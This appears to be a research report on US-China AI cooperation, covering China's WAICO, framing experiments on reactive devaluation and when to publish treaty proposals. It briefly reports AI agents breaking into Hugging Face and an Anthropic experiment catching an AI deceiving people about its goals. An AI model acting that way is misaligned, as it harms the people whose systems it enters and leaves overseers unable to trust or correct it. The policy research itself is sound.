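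The day before Xi's speech, 29 countries signed the agreement to create the World AI Cooperation Organization. According to the lawyer Magliveras (2026), the organization covers only civilian AI and is open to every state. It is supposed to train people, coordinate technical standards, and match countries that need AI with countries that can supply it. Its purposes include dealing with AI risks, but its only permanent organs are a council and a secretariat, so it has nothing like the IAEA's inspectors, though the council can set up further bodies later.

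By 9 November the organisation had 38 founding members and China had become the first to ratify the agreement, but officials were still setting it up, Xinhua reported. It needs three ratifications to begin work, and Magliveras points out that if only three countries had joined at that point, two would be enough to hold a meeting. So far China has mainly delivered training workshops and a 2024 United Nations resolution on AI skills with more than 140 co-sponsors. The state-run Belt and Road News Network lists both among China's achievements.

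In the speech, Xi criticised countries for stretching national security to cover AI, which Fortune (2026) calls a longstanding complaint. Kendra Schaefer, in DigiChina's *Forum*, sees WAICO as an attempt to compete with the United States and steer poorer countries towards Chinese technology. SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* leaves open whether members will have a real say or simply adopt Chinese standards.

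A course or a storm warning is hard to misuse, so this part of the rivalry fits the claim that competition is harmless. Chinese companies that publish their models' weights share something riskier. Schaefer argues that the popularity of these models gives China a rare chance to make other countries dependent on its technology, but that releasing them becomes more dangerous as they improve. AsiaOne reported that China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies in October, but with easier licensing for open-source releases.

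Recipients do not have to choose a side. Turbov (2026), in *Beyond the AI arms race*, describes how the Association of Southeast Asian Nations works with the United States on technical standards, with China on its governance plans and with India on practical skills. A country with three possible partners can ask for more from each, but it can also turn down whichever one asks for safety tests.

### Where the nuclear comparison fails

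A country that wants to misuse a power reactor to make weapons must still enrich uranium or extract plutonium, and both need large plants that inspectors can find. A general AI model has no such gap between its peaceful and harmful uses. A model that helps engineers find and repair flaws in a hospital's software can also find those flaws for a thief. Inspectors can also weigh a stock of plutonium to check whether any is missing, but a similar check wouldn't reveal that someone had copied a model's weights, because copying leaves the original unchanged.

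Other differences make AI easier to share safely. The CIRUS reactor ran for fifty years, while AI chips fall behind within a few years, so buyers need new ones regularly and the supplier keeps some influence. AI suppliers can also offer access to a model over the internet. The closest nuclear equivalent would have been for the supplier to run the power station and sell the electricity.

Timing also matters more for AI than for nuclear technology. If an equally capable model will be free to download in nine months, exporting one today adds at most nine months of danger from that model, whereas the CIRUS reactor may have saved India years. But nine months could be a long time if the model helps users attack systems that nobody has repaired yet, and a large stock of chips remains useful whatever models are available.

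The nuclear studies also count governments that seek one kind of weapon. AI misuse can involve criminals, companies or the model itself, and much of it may never be discovered. A low rate of nuclear proliferation is therefore weak evidence of how often shared AI would be misused.

### Data that could settle it

Researchers would need records of what each country received, because they can learn little about deliveries from agreements and announcements. For each transfer, the records should show the date, the amount of computing power, whether the weights were included and what the recipient promised in return. Governments could publish this while keeping commercial details private.

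Researchers could then compare countries that received a system early with similar ones still waiting for it. If attacks or dangerous experiments increased only after delivery, and investigators could trace them to the shared system, that would be good evidence that sharing caused them. If the attackers had used models that anyone could download, stopping the exports would not have helped. Researchers should also record each recipient's military interest in AI before the offer, because the nuclear studies are weakest on this point.

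Studying the effect of rivalry requires a separate comparison. A power's offer to a country when no one else is bidding shows which safety conditions it wants. Researchers could then see whether it adds computing power and money or drops those conditions once the other power joins in. The withdrawn American chip rule is one example of dropped conditions, though officials had other reasons to dislike it. Twenty or thirty such negotiations, including those that ended without a deal, would be much better evidence than is available now.

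## Whether wording and sponsorship change support for cooperation

A government that wants an AI agreement has to decide who should announce it and how to describe it. Researchers can test both choices by showing different people the same plan, attributed to different sponsors or worded differently. But they have mostly measured whether people like a proposal, not how people would use its parts.

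### Offers from an adversary

Reactive devaluation is the tendency to value an offer less because an adversary made it. *Reactive Devaluation in Negotiation and Conflict Resolution* (Ross, 1995) describes a 1986 street survey by Constance Stillinger, Ross and colleagues. The researchers told pedestrians in the San Francisco Bay Area about a plan for the United States and the Soviet Union to halve their long-range nuclear weapons immediately and abolish the rest over about 15 years. The plan seemed even-handed or favourable to the United States to 90% of people who were told it was Ronald Reagan's, 80% of those told it came from unnamed policy analysts, and 44% of those told it came from Mikhail Gorbachev, who had proposed it.

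The plan was received almost as well when it was attributed to the analysts as when it was attributed to the president, which is the best evidence for using a neutral sponsor. However, the survey covered only passers-by in one part of California and a single offer, and it asked whom the plan favoured rather than whether people would support it. Ross also found devaluation when no foreign enemy was involved. Stanford students who compared two possible concessions on investments linked to South Africa thought less of whichever one the university was about to make.

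Marking down a rival's offer can be reasonable. Suppose 60% of possible plans are fair and 40% favour the Soviet Union, and that Moscow would propose all of the second kind but only half of the fair ones. The chance that a plan from Moscow is fair is then

(0.6 × 0.5) / (0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 1) ≈ 43%.

The figures are invented, but someone who reasoned this way would trust the plan much less, even without any prejudice. A neutral name would help only until that person found out who wrote the plan.

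*Reactive Devaluation Of An "Israeli" Vs. "Palestinian" Peace Proposal* (Maoz, Ward and colleagues, 2002) reports three studies that used real peace plans. Israeli Jews rated an Israeli plan lower when the researchers attributed it to the Palestinians. In the second study, Israeli Jews and Israeli Arabs both rated a Palestinian plan lower when they thought it came from the other side. Jewish hawks also thought that a proposal from a dovish Israeli government was bad for Israel and good for its adversaries, while Jewish doves did not. A domestic sponsor may therefore add little support among people who oppose that sponsor's politics.

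The third study examined whether people read the same terms differently depending on who they think wrote them. For example, they might take a promise to withdraw troops to mean a full withdrawal if it comes from a friend, but a partial one if it comes from an enemy. Precise drafting could reduce that problem, though psychologists also cite these studies as evidence that people devalue a rival's offer even when its terms leave little room for interpretation.

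Later results are mixed. Maoz (2006), in *The effect of news coverage concerning the opponents' reaction to a concession*, gave Israeli Jews a news report about a concession their own side had offered. They viewed the concession more favorably when the report said the Palestinians had rejected it than when it said the Palestinians had accepted it. This time only the doves were affected.

In the spring of 2006, researchers telephoned 450 Israelis and asked them to imagine polls about the Geneva Accords, an unofficial peace plan. Support among other Israelis affected whether people would vote for the plan, with 57% in favor if most Israelis backed it and 39% if most opposed it. Palestinian support made no difference. That second result is only weak evidence against reactive devaluation, because the imagined polls shifted people's beliefs about Palestinian opinion by just half a point on a seven-point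 scale.

Matanock and Garbiras-Díaz (2018), in *Considering concessions*, studied Colombians' support for parts of the peace deal with the FARC, a guerrilla army. One proposal would have created special electoral districts in regions that had suffered in the war. According to *Could Colombia's Peace Process Still Be Derailed?*, published by Political Violence at a Glance, support fell from 44.4% to 31% when respondents heard that the FARC endorsed the proposal, even though they all lived in regions that would benefit. In a separate Colombian experiment, Garbiras-Díaz, García-Sánchez and Matanock found that giving people more information about the peace policies had little effect.

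The content of a deal can matter as much as its sponsor. When respondents to a survey in Azerbaijan were told that Azerbaijan would bear the cost of provisions such as compensating war victims, support fell by about two points on a five-point scale, a drop that few changes of wording could offset.

### Three messages about an arms race

Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe tested messages about AI on 2,000 Americans in 2018. According to GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, part of the report they published in 2019, everyone first read that analysts believed an AI arms race between the United States and China was beginning. One group read nothing else, and each of the other three read a different short news article. In the first, a national security official urged America to invest heavily and stay ahead of China. The second quoted Elon Musk on the risk that the race would lead to a catastrophic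 war. The third gave the same warning but quoted the physicist Stephen Hawking on using AI for the good of all people. Respondents had an equal chance of being placed in any group, according to GovAI's *Topline questionnaire*, so about 500 people saw each version.

Respondents then said how far they agreed with two statements. One called for more investment in military AI, even if that made the race worse. The other called for cooperation with China, even if the United States gave up some advantages. Musk's warning reduced support for investment in military AI but had no detectable effect on support for cooperation. The nationalist message and the appeal to humanity had no detectable effect on support for either policy.

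The size of that reduction is unclear. The chapter reports a 27% fall, while GovAI's executive summary describes support as falling "slightly". Both could be right, because Americans agreed only weakly to begin with. If average agreement were 0.5 on a scale from −2 to +2, a 27% fall would be a shift of about 0.14. The result could also be a fluke. If none of the messages had any effect and the six comparisons were independent, at least one would still pass the usual 5% significance test about a quarter of the time.

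If the effect is real, Musk's warning made people less keen on competing but no keener on cooperating, so it might reduce the chance of capture without changing the chance of adoption. The experiment can't show whether the wording was responsible, because Zhang and Dafoe changed the speaker along with the message. Hawking's warning of the same war had no detectable effect. The nationalist article may have failed because everyone, including the comparison group, had just read about an arms race.

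### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

*Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Lundgren and Tallberg, 2026) reports the largest recent experiment, which varied the content of AI rules rather than how an advocate describes them. In December 2025, 14,239 people in seven countries saw pairs of imaginary regulations with randomly chosen features and picked the one they preferred. Rules that put safety ahead of innovation beat rules that did the reverse by 12 percentage points, or roughly 56% to 44%. International rules beat national ones by only about three points overall, though the preference for them was stronger for AI in warfare than for AI in the workplace or policing. Chinese respondents preferred national rules and Americans had no clear preference, so calling a plan "international" may win the least support in the two countries that matter most to it.

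Direct tests of messages about cooperation have been tiny. *mikko's shortform*, on the forum LessWrong, reports two randomised experiments with 39 and 40 Americans. In one, participants answered a series of questions about whom they would trust with sole control of superintelligent AI. In the other, they imagined being president and deciding whether to attack China after an AI breakthrough there. Neither exercise significantly changed attitudes to cooperation, which were favourable from the start. *Conflict scenarios may increase cooperation estimates* describes a pilot with 42 people in which a similar crisis story made participants think cooperation more likely to happen but no more desirable. With 20 people in each group, an experiment has a good chance of detecting only effects of about 0.9 standard deviations or larger, far more than most short messages produce, so these results provide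 almost no evidence about whether a smaller effect exists.

Polls have larger samples but do not isolate the effect of wording. When the Pew Research Center surveyed Americans in June 2026, 43% said it was extremely or very important for the United States to lead the world in AI, and 22% said it was not too or not at all important. Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* reports that in April a majority of voters preferred stricter rules even if China might take the lead. CISSM (2025), a research centre at the University of Maryland, found that majorities in both parties supported a treaty banning lethal autonomous weapons. Many people evidently want both leadership and limits, so politicians can quote whichever answer is more useful to them.

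In July and August 2026, the research firm Engagious played messages about AI risk to small groups of liberals and conservatives, who turned dials to show their reactions. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports that warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei failed to convince conservatives in the first round. The second-round script instead described AI agents breaking into Hugging Face, and the warning of catastrophe became much more believable. Engagious did not assign people to the scripts at random and also changed other passages, so the comparison is only suggestive. Some conservative men worried that nothing would restrain China if America regulated itself, and most of them supported a binding international agreement.

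The same script also included a request for stronger American export controls on chips. A message that already contains a one-sided measure can therefore win support for safety and be counted as a success in a test of persuasion.

*Beyond Killer Robots* (2026), a survey of 9,000 people in nine countries, found that those who saw greater risks in AI were more supportive of its military uses, which its authors had not expected. This is a correlation, so it does not prove that a warning would increase support. For example, people who follow the news closely might worry more about both AI and foreign armies.

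Experiments in China come closer to measuring the damage from capture. *Public responses to foreign protectionism* (2023) found that American protectionism reduced Chinese citizens' support for trade, and parallel experiments found the same for technology cooperation. Some of the decline came from a wish to retaliate against the United States in particular. If one-sided chip checks had a similar effect, they would make it harder to win support in China for a later joint plan, however carefully it was worded.

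### Choosing sponsors and words

Some of the usual advice about presenting a proposal has experimental support, but none of it comes from a test of capture.

| Advice | Nearest evidence | Tested or inferred? |
|---|---|---|
| Have a neutral body present the plan | In the 1986 survey, 80% thought the analysts' plan fair or favourable, against 44% for Gorbachev's | Tested on a nuclear offer, not on AI |
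| Publish under the names of experts from both sides | Israelis were somewhat readier to vote for a plan when both publics viewed it alike | Inferred |
| Don't advertise the rival's approval | Maoz found that acceptance by the rival lowered ratings; the telephone experiment found no effect | Tested, with mixed results |
| Describe the race itself as the danger | GovAI found less support for military investment, but no more for cooperation | Tested once, in 2018 |
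| Use words that mean the same when a rival repeats them | People read terms differently depending on the author | Inferred |

A neutral sponsor works better on some subjects than on others. *Mapping the Boundaries of Elite Cues* (Guisinger and Saunders 2016) tested messages on a range of international issues. On some, even experts from the opposing side could change people's minds, while on others only messages from a political party did. If AI becomes a partisan issue in the United States, a neutral institute may need a Republican and a Democrat to present its plan.

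The case for joint authorship rests partly on the telephone experiment in Israel. Among people told that the Israeli and Palestinian publics both supported the Geneva Accords, that both opposed them, or nothing about either public's view, 55% would vote for the plan. Among those told that the two publics disagreed, 46% would. The gap narrowly missed the usual standard for statistical significance, and nobody in the experiment saw a jointly written plan. Joint authorship might still help guard against capture. If the US government adopted only the checks on China, the American co-authors could publicly object that it had left out half of their proposal. Chinese co-authors might not be free to criticize their own government in the same way.

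A proposal should name everyone it binds, so that it keeps its meaning when others repeat it. "Unsafe AI must not be allowed to spread" lets each government decide that the other's AI is the unsafe kind. "Neither the United States nor China will train a model above this limit until inspectors from both have checked its data centres" is clumsier, but an American official who quotes it also promises to admit Chinese inspectors. The official would have to change the sentence to use it only against China, and others could see the change.

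Shared vocabulary can hide a disagreement. *Negotiating Primacy* (Cameron 2025) describes how the United States and the Soviet Union both used "strategic stability" to justify their aims in the nuclear talks of the 1980s but meant different things by it. The treaty they signed in 1991 followed the American meaning and helped shift the nuclear balance against Moscow. "Super intelligence" may cause a similar problem because the Chinese text of the 2026 agreement does not use the term. An annex of definitions with worked examples would help more than a slogan that appeals to both leaders.

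### Why officials may react differently

Officials might be less sensitive than pedestrians to who made an arms offer, because they have specialists who can read every clause, while a pedestrian judges the offer in a minute or two. When Gorbachev made the real offer in January 1986, the Reagan administration debated it for more than a month, and its reply addressed only the first part, according to the National Security Archive.

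Officials also have reasons to be more suspicious than the public. Their job is to ask why a rival wants a deal, and political opponents will attack them if they seem to have been fooled. Floyd Spence, a US congressman, said that the Soviets would accept a SALT treaty only if it was in their best interests, and that such a treaty could not be in America's. His reasoning applies reactive devaluation to any treaty the Soviets would accept, so changing the sponsor would not have overcome it.

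Winning over the public does not necessarily move politicians. Williamson's *What do politicians know about citizens' preferences for peace agreement provisions?* summarises an experiment in which Colombian legislators could be wrong about what voters thought of the peace deal, and learning the truth did not necessarily change their own positions. Lundgren and Tallberg found no significant difference between "elite" respondents and others in their views on national versus international rules. But they defined elites as people with good education, high incomes and professional or managerial jobs, few of whom would negotiate a treaty.

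### An experiment on captured proposals

To study capture, researchers would have to give people a chance to misuse a plan. They could randomly assign participants to three groups. One would read about the AI race but see no proposal. Another would also read a plan for chip checks that one country could run alone. The third would read a plan for checks that work only if both countries take part. All participants would then learn that talks had stalled and divide a budget among joint checks, tools for use only against the rival, faster AI development and unrelated spending.

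The group that read no proposal would be the baseline for measuring residual harm. Suppose 30% of that group put most of the money into one-sided tools or faster development, compared with 45% of those who read about checks one country could run alone and 32% of those who read about two-sided checks. The proposal for one-country checks would have raised that share by 15 percentage points and the proposal for two-sided checks by only two, a difference that approval ratings would not show.

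Detecting a rise from 30% to 40% would take about 350 people per group, and detecting a rise to 35% would take about 1,400. A larger version could vary the sponsor and the wording separately, so that a result like Musk's could not be confused with the effect of his name. Researchers should repeat the budget question a few weeks later, after participants read that the rival has made a breakthrough, because a government may start to misuse a plan only long after it was proposed.

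Former officials should also take part, perhaps in a crisis exercise where they can rewrite the plan instead of choosing from a list. A few dozen officials would be too few for precise percentages, but they might find uses for the plan that its drafters had missed. The same exercise could run in China, with some participants told that Washington had applied an earlier plan only to China. If those participants rejected a two-sided plan that the others accepted, researchers would have a direct measure of how much one capture reduces support for the next proposal.

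## The cases for publishing proposals early and for holding them back

An author who has carefully designed and worded a proposal must still decide when to publish it. Publishing early gives officials time to get used to the idea, but also gives rivals time to find its weaknesses. The alternative is to prepare a reserve proposal and withhold it from the public until a policy window opens, which is a short period when a major policy change becomes politically possible.

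Nobody has compared publishing early with holding back for proposed AI agreements. The evidence comes from general research on how governments adopt policies and from advocates' accounts of their own campaigns.

### How an idea becomes policy

The best-known model of policy windows comes from the political scientist John Kingdon, who studied the US federal government. In his model, officials come to see some condition as a problem, specialists work on solutions, and the political mood shifts with elections and pressure campaigns, all more or less separately. Policy changes when a recognised problem, a ready solution and favourable politics coincide, which they rarely do for long.

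Solutions usually take the longest to develop. *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (Kingdon, 1984) describes specialists trying out ideas over lunch, circulating papers, holding hearings and drafting bills, then amending their proposals and trying again. This "softening up" can take years. *Three habits of successful policy entrepreneurs* (Cairney, 2018) quotes Kingdon as writing that once a policy window opens, "it is too late to develop a new proposal from scratch".

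Kingdon was referring to researchers, congressional staff and budget officials. Ideas need long exposure to this group, but much of that exposure can happen without the public or a foreign government hearing about it.

The model has limits. Cairney complains that most scholars apply it superficially, which makes it hard to test. In a severe crisis, officials may abandon familiar ideas along with the people who promoted them. Cairney also cites a Chinese case in which a proposal attracted attention partly because the bureaucracy could not handle it in the usual way, so softening up may matter less in China than in the United States.

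An agreement between rivals also needs a policy window to be open in both governments at the same time. If each government's window were open for two months a year, at unrelated times, the two would overlap for only about ten days a year on average. A crisis that alarmed both governments could open both windows at once, but *From Agenda Setting to Policy Adoption* (Signé, 2026) reports research showing that crises do not open windows automatically. Much depends on whether the cause of the crisis is clear and whether organised groups are ready to act.

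### The case for publishing early

Officials in a hurry tend to use ideas they already know. The blogger gabsherm argues in *The Pre-Positioning Problem* that the content of American crisis laws comes almost entirely from proposals already written and people already trusted. A proposal should be short enough to anchor a negotiation, and the staff who will draft the law should have seen it beforehand. Companies have a head start, with more than 3,500 registered federal lobbyists working on AI.

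Advocates also have little time to think once a crisis begins. *You yes you need a February 2020 checklist for AI policy* (2026), a memo named after the last weeks before COVID-19 came to dominate American politics, describes asking people in AI safety what they would do in such a moment. Most had no specific answer beyond flying to Washington and talking to everyone they knew. The memo recommends that every organisation write a detailed plan for its one to three most likely crises and update it twice a year. Some readers told its author that such planning had helped them respond when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

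These arguments support preparing proposals early more than they support publishing them early. gabsherm concedes that all three American laws in the post came about through relationships inside government, although the recommendations used after the SolarWinds hack were already public.

A clearer advantage of publication is that it attracts criticism. Rehman noticed that the Chip Security Act's "periodic" inspections need not be unannounced, a flaw any outsider could point out. Authors may be especially bad at seeing how a competitor could misuse their plan. A Chinese engineer reading an American design, for example, would probably ask at once who held the signing keys.

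Early publicity can also teach people how to interpret a crisis. Many advocates hope for a warning shot, an alarming event short of catastrophe that reveals a larger danger. Holly Elmore, founder of the campaign group PauseAI US, thinks most such events would pass without effect. In *The myth of AI "warning shots" as cavalry*, Elmore (2025) imagines an AI that controls intensive-care machines killing several thousand patients. One hospital blames a power cut and another a faulty update. By the time investigators find the real cause, much of the public has lost interest.

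According to Elmore, an event works as a warning shot only if people already know that it would confirm the danger, recognise it quickly and can see what to do next. Even AI safety researchers have failed to meet these conditions. They had long agreed that catching an AI deliberately deceiving people about its goals would be a reason to stop development, but when an Anthropic experiment found something of the kind, they argued about whether it counted.

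Elmore's main positive example is personal. ChatGPT persuaded Elmore to change careers, but Elmore had already spent years thinking about language and computers, so the example is weak evidence of how the public would react. Elmore also wants to teach people a general outlook in which the natural response to an AI accident is to pause and investigate. That goal is a reason to explain the danger early, but a treaty's technical annexes could still be published later.

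Explaining the danger is also risky, because a government may respond to a warning by racing. *Will there be warning shots?* (2025), an online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describes a scenario in which terrorists use AI to make a biological weapon, and AI companies might then argue that they must hurry to build a better AI for defence. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that people in government need to be worried about superintelligence before such an event, or they will draw the wrong lesson from it.

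### The case for holding back

Anton Leicht, a policy specialist at the think tank KIRA, makes the fullest argument that advocates moved too soon in *The End Of The Beginning For AI Policy* (2024). Safety organisations used the opportunity for AI policy that ChatGPT created in late 2022 to seek binding rules for systems that did not exist yet. Leicht doubts that their campaigns made comprehensive safety laws by 2028 much more likely.

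In Leicht's view, these campaigns damaged advocates' credibility. To justify strict rules, advocates had to describe vivid dangers. They usually added careful qualifications, but officials remembered the frightening scenarios. Some officials came to believe that AI-designed diseases were a more urgent threat than the evidence supported, and they trusted the advocates less when later studies suggested that the current risk was limited. The rules were also easy to dislike because they imposed paperwork immediately to protect against future harm.

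The campaigns also brought opponents together. Investors, start-ups and academics who favoured open models joined in opposing California's SB 1047, the 2024 bill that would have required safety tests, and many kept opposing it even after its sponsors made concessions. Leicht expected them to be more effective next time because they now knew one another and which arguments worked.

Early publication also gives a competitor longer to take over an idea. The bill for one-sided chip location checks, for example, reached the Senate within a year and a half of Brass and Aarne's design. Suppose a published proposal has a 20% chance of capture each year, an invented figure. The chance of capture within three years is then

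1 − 0.8³ ≈ 49%,

but within six months it is only about 11%. An author who knew when the window would open could publish shortly before it and avoid most of the risk. Nobody knows that date, though elections are more predictable than accidents.

One reply to Elmore is that advocates can persuade patiently and still keep some proposals in reserve. They would build relationships now, avoid claims that might damage their reputation, and have finished plans ready for when officials are paying attention. *The Milton Friedman Model of Policy Change* describes a similar approach. It reports that congressional staff were easy to meet and often sympathetic, but most were waiting for a crisis. Anyone who pressed them for a radical policy too early risked being dismissed as "not serious". The essay still advises advocates to publish their predictions and proposals somewhere they can point to later.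 They can do this by posting a plan online without campaigning for it, though rivals would also be able to read it.

### What has happened since Leicht's critique

Events have supported some of Leicht's argument. Donald Trump revoked Joe Biden's executive order on AI, as Leicht had feared. Opponents of regulation set up a well-funded political group, Leading the Future, and in late 2025 persuaded Trump to sign an order meant to override state AI laws. *The Next Three Phases of AI Politics* (Leicht, 2026) describes the order as a temporary measure, because its supporters had failed to get the same policy through Congress.

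But the early campaigns may have achieved more than they seemed to in 2024. California and New York have since passed laws that require developers of the most advanced models to publish their safety policies. The senator who had written SB 1047 also wrote California's law, SB 53, which requires much less of companies. This is probably an example of what Kingdon called softening up, in which a failed proposal returns in a form that more people can accept. The Senate also voted 99 to 1 in 2025 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. None of this proves that SB 1047 helped, since concern about AI was growing anyway.

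Leicht's preferred alternative has not been entirely safe either. The 2024 article praised the AI safety institutes for building expertise while mostly avoiding party politics. Within months, the Trump administration had renamed the American institute and given it a more competitive mission.

The clearest test of whether governments use published ideas came in 2026, after Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview found thousands of previously unknown software flaws. The White House revived government review of powerful models before release, a Biden-era idea that Trump's officials had mocked, according to Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*. Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun* reports that the result was improvised, even though researchers had spent years proposing frameworks for this situation. Officials adopted a familiar general idea and ignored most of the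 detailed work. Early publicity may be enough to make officials aware of an idea, but advocates probably need direct contact with them to get the details used.

Leicht expects another short window in 2027, after the new Congress meets in January and before the presidential primaries make compromise harder. Lawmakers will want to be seen acting on AI, and Leicht advises attaching safety measures to subjects voters already care about, such as children and jobs. An agreement with China to inspect each other's data centres would be hard to attach to either, so 2027 may be a poor time for the proposals most at risk of capture.

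Some advocates think the opportunity has already arrived. *The bottleneck is political will not research* (2026) argues that the release of Claude Fable 5 brought a brief period of attention, though policymakers were worrying about the wrong risks. Anyone who holds a proposal back should decide in advance what kind of event would be enough to release it, because otherwise there will always be a reason to wait for a bigger one.

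### Between publishing and waiting

An author can circulate a proposal privately. Signé notes that people who promote a policy may seek broad support for the general idea but draft the details in small, closed groups that exclude opponents. Private circulation provides some of the exposure Kingdon thought necessary, but it can make capture easier if only one government sees the plan. American officials could adopt the checks on China and drop the checks on the United States, and few outsiders would know anything was missing. Showing the draft to experts from both countries at the same time would reduce this danger and bring in the critics most likely to spot a one-sided use.

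Authors could also publish their principles and withhold the details. For example, an author might argue publicly that neither country should have to prove anything about its chips unless the other does too, but withhold a design for licences that can shut chips down. The public part would help people interpret a crisis without giving a competitor a tool. But officials can attach a vague principle to almost anything, as the European Commission did with "CERN for AI". Cairney warns that policymakers often choose vague solutions during a window of opportunity and never work out the specifics. A published principle should therefore include the condition that binds both sides.

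Governments could also build institutions first and settle the rules later. In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock (2026) argue that governments should avoid strict AI regulation for now but spend almost without limit on the capacity to regulate well. They reason that AI might transform society within ten years, that nobody can predict how, and that a competent regulator takes years to build. They would start by requiring companies to report on their most advanced models, protecting whistleblowers, hiring experts and paying for better tests. The burden on companies could be very light. Winter and Bullock estimate that one abandoned American reporting rule would have required about five companies to send an email every few months.

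A government with more power over AI may abuse it, so Winter and Bullock leave new emergency powers off their list and rely on elected politicians to supervise the rest. The risk of competitive capture looks modest, because an American agency that collects reports from American companies gains no hold over China, though some of their measures do favour one side, such as protecting American models from Chinese theft. The larger drawback is that national institutions don't produce an international agreement by themselves. Winter and Bullock do not want a treaty banning frontier AI development and see no realistic chance of one soon. Still, inspectors and model testers would be useful to any later treaty, and a crisis would be a bad time to start hiring them. A 2026 article in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, warns that a government without such staff may have to choose between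 a crackdown and doing nothing when the next dangerous model appears.

Winter and Bullock also suggest if-then commitments, rules that take effect only when a stated event occurs. The United States and China might agree that if any model passes an agreed test of doing AI research without human help, both will admit inspectors to their largest data centres within 30 days. Governments may find such commitments easier to sign while the event seems remote. Critics can also examine the terms before anyone is under pressure.

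But the trigger is hard to write. SB 1047 would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Within months, DeepSeek had trained the base for a leading model in a final run that apparently cost less than $6 million. A regulator could update such a threshold within one country, but two rivals would have to agree on each change. The first country to reach the trigger would also have the most to gain from denying it, because it would be ahead. An if-then commitment between rivals therefore needs working verification before the trigger is reached, even if the limits take effect later.

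### What secrecy costs

Reserve proposals can leak. If 50 people know about a plan and each has a 1% chance of revealing it in any year (an invented figure), the chance of a leak within two years is

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%.

With ten people the figure falls to about 18%, but they will miss more of the plan's faults, and fewer officials will be ready to use it.

A leak would probably do more damage than ordinary publication, because readers would want to know why the plan's writers had hidden it. According to Platformer, David Sacks, who advised Trump on AI, had already spoken of a "doomer industrial complex" that used fear to win regulation. Treaties drafted in secret and held back until a disaster would seem to confirm his claim. Chinese officials might reasonably suspect that an American group had kept its plan from them because the plan was aimed at them. People the rules would bind could also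 complain that they had no chance to object until an emergency made objecting difficult.

Someone else may publish the same idea. If five groups have thought of it independently and each has a 30% chance of publishing, there is an 83% chance that at least one will. A group that stays silent then prevents little capture, so publishing would add little residual harm. Secrecy makes most sense for designs that few people could produce.

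Even a well-kept plan may be used in a crisis it does not fit. *Lessons from the Iraq War for AI policy* notes that the attacks of 11 September 2001 made it easier for people who already wanted to invade Iraq to argue for war, although Iraq had not carried out the attacks. Yudkowsky and Soares cite the same case as a reason for hope, since politicians might use a minor AI disaster to ban superintelligence. Long public discussion makes people more likely to notice when a plan does not fit the event.

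### Choosing a date by the harm from capture

The test that weighs a proposal's expected benefit, pB, against its expected harm, qH, can also compare publication dates. The earlier example, with a benefit of 80, a 20% chance of adoption and a 50% chance of capture, can represent early publication. Holding the proposal back lowers the chance of adoption to 8%, because officials will be less familiar with the plan and a window may never open, but it also lowers the chance of capture to 10%. All these figures are invented. The table shows the expected value at three levels of residual harm.

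| | Residual harm of 10 | Residual harm of 24 | Residual harm of 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish early | 16 − 5 = 11 | 16 − 12 = 4 | 16 − 30 = −14 |
| Hold back | 6.4 − 1 = 5.4 | 6.4 − 2.4 = 4 | 6.4 − 6 = 0.4 |

Publishing early is better when capture would do less than 24 units of harm, and holding back is better above that. Safer designs can therefore be published sooner. Above 64 units, even holding back has a negative value, and the author would do better not to write the plan.

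The risk of leaks makes holding back less attractive. Suppose a withheld proposal has a one-in-four chance of leaking, and a leak would raise the chance of capture to 50% and halve the chance of adoption to 4%. Overall, the proposal then has a 7% chance of adoption and a 20% chance of capture. With a residual harm of 60, the value of withholding it falls from 0.4 to −6.4, which is still better than publishing but worse than never writing the proposal. The level of residual harm above which holding back is better than publishing rises from 24 to about 35.

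Publishing only the principles might do better than either. If it gave a 14% chance of adoption, a 40% chance of capture and a residual harm of 15, it would be worth 5.2, far more than publishing the dangerous version at any date. This holds only if the withheld details are the dangerous part and officials can get them quickly when they have a chance to adopt the proposal.

Authors will rarely know the residual harm precisely enough to tell whether it is above or below 24. But they can ask a few people from each country to try to misuse a draft before deciding when to publish it. If the reviewers find a serious one-sided use, changing the design may be worth more than waiting. In this example, holding back the version with a harm of 60 is worth 0.4, while a redesign that cuts the harm to 10 makes early publication worth 11.

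## What past crises show about proposals prepared in advance

Kingdon thought that advocates needed a proposal ready before a policy window opened. Past crises offer a rough check on this. In each case it helps to know whether governments adopted a plan that already existed, whether the plan was public, who controlled it, and whether its purpose changed when it was adopted.

### Five conditions for an agreement

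A comparison of Three Mile Island, Chernobyl, the ozone hole and COVID-19 was written to judge what an AI warning shot might achieve. It suggests that an international agreement is more likely when an organisation already exists that can bring governments together and draft a treaty, the cause of the harm is clear, the harm crosses borders, governments' interests align, and someone has a workable solution ready.

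COVID-19 met only some of these conditions. It reached every country, and the World Health Organization already existed, but governments argued about where the virus came from and rich countries bought vaccines for themselves first. The resulting treaty took more than three years to negotiate, has no direct means of enforcement and does not include the United States.

The list is a useful guide, but once a treaty is signed, it is easy to conclude that governments' interests must have been aligned. The Fukushima accident of 2011 received the same top severity rating as Chernobyl but led only to a non-binding action plan, perhaps because the treaties written after Chernobyl already covered much of what was needed. Only the last condition on the list concerns prepared proposals, and a proposal can be ready without being public.

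### Chernobyl and guidelines written beforehand

On 26 April 1986 a reactor exploded at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine. The Soviet government admitted the accident only after workers at a Swedish nuclear plant detected the fallout two days later and Sweden demanded an explanation. On 26 September, IAEA members adopted two treaties. One requires a country to warn others promptly about an accident that could send dangerous radiation across a border. The other sets out how countries can ask for and provide help.

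The idea was more than twenty years old. IAEA (1986), an article in the agency's bulletin, traces it to a 1963 agreement on emergency help among the Nordic countries. In 1964 the agency's members asked for more such agreements. Experts drafted model agreements, which the agency sent to governments in June 1967. Nearly twenty years later, the Nordic agreement was still the only one the agency itself had joined, although many European neighbours had made their own arrangements to warn each other.

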